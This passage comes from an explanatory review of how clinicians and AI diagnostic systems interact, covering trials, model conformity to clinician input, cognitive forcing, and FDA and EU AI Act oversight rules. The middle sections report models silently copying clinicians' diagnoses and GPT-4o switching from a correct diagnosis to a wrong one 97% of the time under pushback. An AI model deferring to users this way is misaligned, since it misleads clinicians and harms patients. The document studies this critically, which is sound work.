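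The trial also did not measure probabilities. At the end, 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the AI-second group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential. Their answers had improved on average, but the researchers asked about confidence once rather than for each case, so the responses cannot show whether physicians also became more confident in the cases where their scores fell.

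Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, because ordinary GPT-4 had brought almost no benefit in Goh's trial. That comparison is weak because no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

### When the AI follows the clinician

Under the system's instructions, the AI was supposed to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases in which the physician went first, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when the researchers compared physicians' answers with analyses from the group in which the AI went first and had not seen those answers. The sample came from only two of the six clinical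 cases, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this influence on 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models released by the end of 2025, with different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analyzed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

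- **No clinician input:** the model saw only the case.
- **Expert input:** it also saw a differential containing the correct diagnosis, along with appropriate next steps.
- **Misleading input:** it saw the same differential with the correct diagnosis removed, along with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

On average, expert input raised the share of the models' lists that contained the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, while misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. All 21 versions improved significantly with expert input, and 14 did significantly worse with misleading input. Misleading input had the largest effect on GPT-4o, whose share fell by 29.8 points, and almost no effect on two versions of Gemini 3 Pro.

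A model could improve just by copying the expert's list, so the 20.4-point gain does not measure better reasoning alone. The 5.4-point loss is easier to interpret and resembles people's tendency to neglect unlisted diagnoses. The researchers removed the right diagnosis from the misleading differential without adding a wrong one, and the models became more likely to omit the right diagnosis too. The poor next steps may have contributed to this.

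Clinicians can easily notice this influence when a model writes "I agree", but not when it copies a diagnosis from their input into its own analysis without showing its source. Lopez and colleagues therefore suggest getting the AI's differential before entering any human reasoning, at least with models that conform easily.

Another option is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. When the researchers added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models they tested recovered the coverage lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. For GPT-5 without its reasoning setting, misleading input had reduced coverage from 75.5% to 65.1%.

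The researchers also tested how the models responded when simulated clinicians argued with them. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis, it always switched to the right one after the clinician argued for it. But when it had started with the right diagnosis, it switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so a clinician who persuades GPT-4o learns almost nothing about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched 26–28% of the time when the clinician was right and 6–7% when the clinician was wrong, so persuading it was harder but more informative.

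### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician gives a diagnosis a probability of 50%, and an AI that has not seen the clinician's opinion lists that diagnosis in 80% of cases where it is correct and 20% of cases where it is wrong. If the AI lists the diagnosis, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the probability to 80%.

Now suppose the AI is shown the clinician's diagnosis and copies it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have left it out. The AI will then list the diagnosis in 90% of cases where the diagnosis is correct and 60% where it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5.

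| | AI has not seen the clinician's diagnosis | AI has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI lists the diagnosis when it is correct | 80% | 90% |
| AI lists the diagnosis when it is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Probability after the AI lists it | 80% | 60% |
| Probability after the AI omits it | 20% | 20% |

A clinician who treats the AI as an independent second opinion would therefore estimate 80% when the correct probability is 60%. In this example, disagreement from the AI is less common than it would be from an independent source but just as informative, because copying removes the same fraction of omissions whether the diagnosis is correct or wrong. If the AI still leaves out a diagnosis after being shown that the clinician favors it, the clinician should take the omission seriously.

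The clinician's agreement is also less informative if they have read the AI's list first. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted in the case and their own answers together. A system could instead run the AI on the case alone, hide its list until the clinician has answered, and then compare the two.

Having the clinician go first would not make the two opinions fully independent. The medical record may already contain the clinician's suspicions, and the clinician and the AI may rely on the same findings. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment overlooked this kind of overlap, even though they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall.

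### Requiring an answer before the advice

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing. This means designing a task to interrupt automatic judgments and make people think more carefully. Other forms delay the advice or require people to consider why it might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came partly from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

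*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also describes an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review, reports that forcing can make automation bias worse.

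One reason may be that writing down an answer does not ensure that a clinician will examine the advice that follows. Some can enter a quick guess to get past the screen. Others who have thought carefully may become attached to their answer and dismiss good advice, which would reduce automation bias but also lower accuracy.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* notes that people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In Everett's trial, however, 95% of physicians in the AI-second group and 96% in the AI-first group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They were volunteers with time set aside for the task, so acceptance might be lower in a busy clinic.

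The AI-second group averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six AI-second participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half per case may be acceptable for difficult cases, but not for every routine one, such as a sore throat.

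A clinical test of forcing would give one group the AI's advice immediately and the other group the same advice only after they had committed to an answer. Everett's trial also changed the AI's input, so it did not isolate the effect of timing. The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues tested a warning signal and let physicians consult ChatGPT whenever they chose.

### DiagLink and the claim of no anchoring

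Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this clean test in *DIAGLINK*. Their system, DiagLink, combines GPT-4.1 with a database of medical relationships. It questions the patient and shows the physician three possible diagnoses with supporting evidence. One version showed these predictions immediately, and another showed them only after the physician had confirmed a diagnosis.

Twelve physicians diagnosed people acting out 12 cases. Each physician saw three patients and used a different system with each one, either one of the two versions or a more basic system.

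| | Predictions shown immediately | Predictions shown after the physician's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average time | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The researchers found no significant difference in the leading diagnosis between the immediate and delayed versions (p = 1.00) and concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect. Their test had too few cases to support that conclusion. The immediate version was right in nine of the 12 cases, so even if the delayed version had been right in all 12, the two would have differed in only three. The p-value would then have been 0.25, still far from significant.

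As in Everett's trial, overall accuracy is a poor measure of anchoring. But the researchers describe one case where the immediate predictions left out the correct diagnosis. The patient had lung scarring caused by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, but could not remember the drug's name. DiagLink suggested three other causes of scarring, and the physician gave the same three.

The list may have anchored the physician, or the physician may have reached the same conclusions from the same incomplete history. DiagLink's output also included a recommendation to find out the antibiotic's name, which could have led to the correct diagnosis. Distinguishing anchoring from a shared mistake would take many cases like this one, with some physicians seeing the wrong list before answering and others seeing it only afterward.

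## What US and EU rules assume about lists and independent review

In the United States, whether diagnostic software shows one diagnosis or several can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act does not make this distinction, but it does require that the people overseeing certain AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

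### The US test for software that is not a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a software function has to meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
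2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

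A ranked list of possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks on a scan fails the first two criteria, so it is a device. A list based on symptoms and laboratory results can meet all four. The government can still regulate excluded software if it issues an order finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Lists and single answers

The third criterion mentions recommendations but not lists. In its first final guidance, published in September 2022, the FDA interpreted the criterion to cover a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction.

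The FDA reasoned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list, because users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. To support this, it cited a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference.

The FDA's definition of automation bias covers commission errors as well as omission errors, such as failing to test for a disease because it isn't on the list. The argument for lists mainly addresses commission errors. Offering several diagnoses may discourage a clinician from accepting the first one, but it doesn't help the clinician think of a disease that isn't listed.

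Even the argument about following wrong advice has weak support in diagnosis. In the 2026 experiment, US radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as five ranked diagnoses than when it came as one, although differences in the advice itself may explain much of that result.

Industry critics objected to the 2022 guidance for other reasons. They said it forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even when clinical guidelines clearly favored one option, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, also argued that the FDA had added conditions without a basis in the statute.

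The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large.

Under the revision, software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. This policy is called enforcement discretion. The table assumes that the software meets the other criteria unless the row indicates otherwise:

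| What the software provides | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Several diagnoses based on symptoms and laboratory results | Not a device | Not a device |
| One diagnosis, when no other is clinically appropriate | Device | Device, but with enforcement discretion |
| One diagnosis, when others are also appropriate | Device | Device |
| Diagnoses for a time-critical decision | Device | Device |
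| Several diagnoses based on a medical image | Device | Device |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that enforcement discretion gives developers less security than exclusion from the definition, because the FDA can withdraw that discretion for a product or a whole category.

### When one diagnosis is enough

In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) apply the policy to differential diagnosis. Their example is software that uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to present several diagnoses, or just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A clinician must still review, revise and finalize the result.

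This reasonably answers the complaint about artificial choice, since padding a list with far-fetched diagnoses could waste time and tests. But an article in the National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate, and "highly improbable" is too vague to settle that.

Suppose a system gives irritable bowel syndrome a probability of 97% and bowel cancer 3%. A developer might call cancer highly improbable and show only irritable bowel syndrome. But if the benefit of investigating a patient who has cancer is 49 times the harm of investigating one who doesn't, investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above 2%. The software would have hidden a disease the clinician should test for. A better rule would compare each alternative's probability with the threshold for acting on it, which is much lower for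 cancer than for a harmless condition.

The 2022 guidance may also have discouraged developers from showing a probability for each diagnosis, because it treated a risk probability or score for a specific disease as a specific output, which fails the third criterion. Developers therefore had a legal reason to show only a ranking. In 2026, the FDA extended enforcement discretion to some risk predictions, including one for future cardiovascular events, but none of the webinar's examples is a list with a probability for each diagnosis.

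### What the clinician must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling:

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the information it needs and how to obtain it;
- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data used and the results of clinical studies;
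- show relevant information about the patient and point out unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data.

These are recommendations, so a developer can meet the criterion in another way. The guidance gives examples of tools that fail it and are devices, even though they list several options. One ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Another lists follow-up options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing what information it used or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

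The webinar adds that developers should avoid information overload by putting the details most relevant to the decision first. That is sensible, but it gives developers considerable control over what a busy clinician reads.

Time pressure can also make software fail the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. The pathology experiment gives this some support, since participants moved further toward the AI's estimate under a ten-second countdown.

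In 2022, the FDA counted urgency against software under both the third and fourth criteria. The 2026 revision removed it from the third. The January 6 text still contained at least one leftover reference, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight, and the FDA issued a corrected version on January 29. The change makes little difference to software for urgent diagnosis, which still fails the fourth criterion, because enforcement discretion covers only failures of the third. According to Faruq and Deoras, software that predicts future cardiovascular events can qualify for discretion, but not if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

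Their webinar also repeats the FDA's definition of automation bias and its concern about urgency, but not the earlier claim that single answers are riskier than lists.

A clinician could review everything the FDA guidance recommends for each listed diagnosis and still not learn why another diagnosis is missing. The unknowns the guidance mentions are gaps in the patient's data, not diseases the software might have overlooked. Study results could help if they showed how often the list includes the correct diagnosis for different kinds of patients. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to assess the software's performance and limitations, but its recommendations do not single out this measure, so a developer could report how often the first diagnosis is correct and leave out how often the whole list misses the correct one.

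### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the EU's current rule on human oversight, which applies to AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

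They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system's output. Under the article, this applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which would include systems that produce diagnosis lists of any length.

People can know about a bias and still be affected by it, so awareness is a modest aim. The Berlin students knew that the correct diagnosis might be missing from their checklist, yet their confidence rose about as much with incomplete lists as with complete ones. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, which could include its coverage, but it does not mention coverage or omitted options.

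Medical software is high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the high-risk category to cover the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision-support software (*Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*). Some lower-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside that category.

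The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems that the AI Act lists by use, the date is December 2, 2027. EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the original dates risked a significant increase in costs.

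Several other provisions could limit the effect of Article 14 on diagnostic software:

- **Older products:** if a developer puts a system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
- **Overlap with device law:** the European Commission can limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where device law already provides equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by August 2, 2027.
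- **Training:** organizations that provide or use AI must support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Taylor Wessing also describes a proposed revision of device law that would leave the AI Act with only a limited role for medical devices.

The weaker training duty matters because Article 14 depends on people as well as design. A developer can build a warning into the screen, but a hospital decides how many patients a clinician sees and how much time the clinician has to check the advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the law as dividing responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between developers and the organizations that use their systems. Article 14 lets developers identify measures for those organizations to carry out, but its requirement on awareness of automation bias concerns how the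 developer supplies the system.

### The premise of independent review

Both sets of rules assume that a person who can review the basis of advice will judge it independently. The FDA nearly says this when it explains that excluded software gives users enough information that they do not rely primarily on its recommendations. Article 14 assumes less, because it treats oversight as one of several protections, aimed especially at risks that remain after the developer has met the other requirements.

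It makes sense to require reviewable advice because a clinician who cannot see which findings a system used is unlikely to notice that it missed one. Regulators can also inspect a label or screen before a product goes on sale, but they cannot observe how every clinician will reason with it.

Being able to review advice does not ensure that a clinician will review it well. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), an unsigned article on the website DocNotes, supports the FDA's principle but warns that explanations will vary in quality. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one interviewee complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

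The experiments partly support these critics. Physicians in Pakistan did much worse with planted errors despite training in AI, and dermatology physicians often gave up a correct answer when one of CORA's citations seemed to support a wrong one. These results show that a regulator cannot infer independent judgment from access to the evidence alone, though they do not show that such access is useless.

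### What developers have to demonstrate

The US test depends on what the software is intended to do, so a developer does not have to show that clinicians remain independent in practice. If the software meets all four criteria, the FDA's device requirements do not apply. In the guidance, the FDA recommends studies of whether the algorithm and its recommendations are valid, and it mentions usability testing only for some cases. The agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

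The EU will require more. Under the Digital Omnibus, the assessment that a high-risk medical device must pass before sale includes compliance with Article 14, so a developer will have to show how its design lets clinicians understand, question and override the output. But Article 14 does not set a minimum for how often clinicians must catch an error, or specify an experiment to measure it.

Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 requires developers to test clinicians with lists that omit the correct diagnosis. Device law and other parts of the AI Act have their own testing requirements, so an assessor might still request such a test of a particular product. The EU's forthcoming standards and guidelines could make these tests routine. The Berlin checklist experiment showed that they need not be elaborate.
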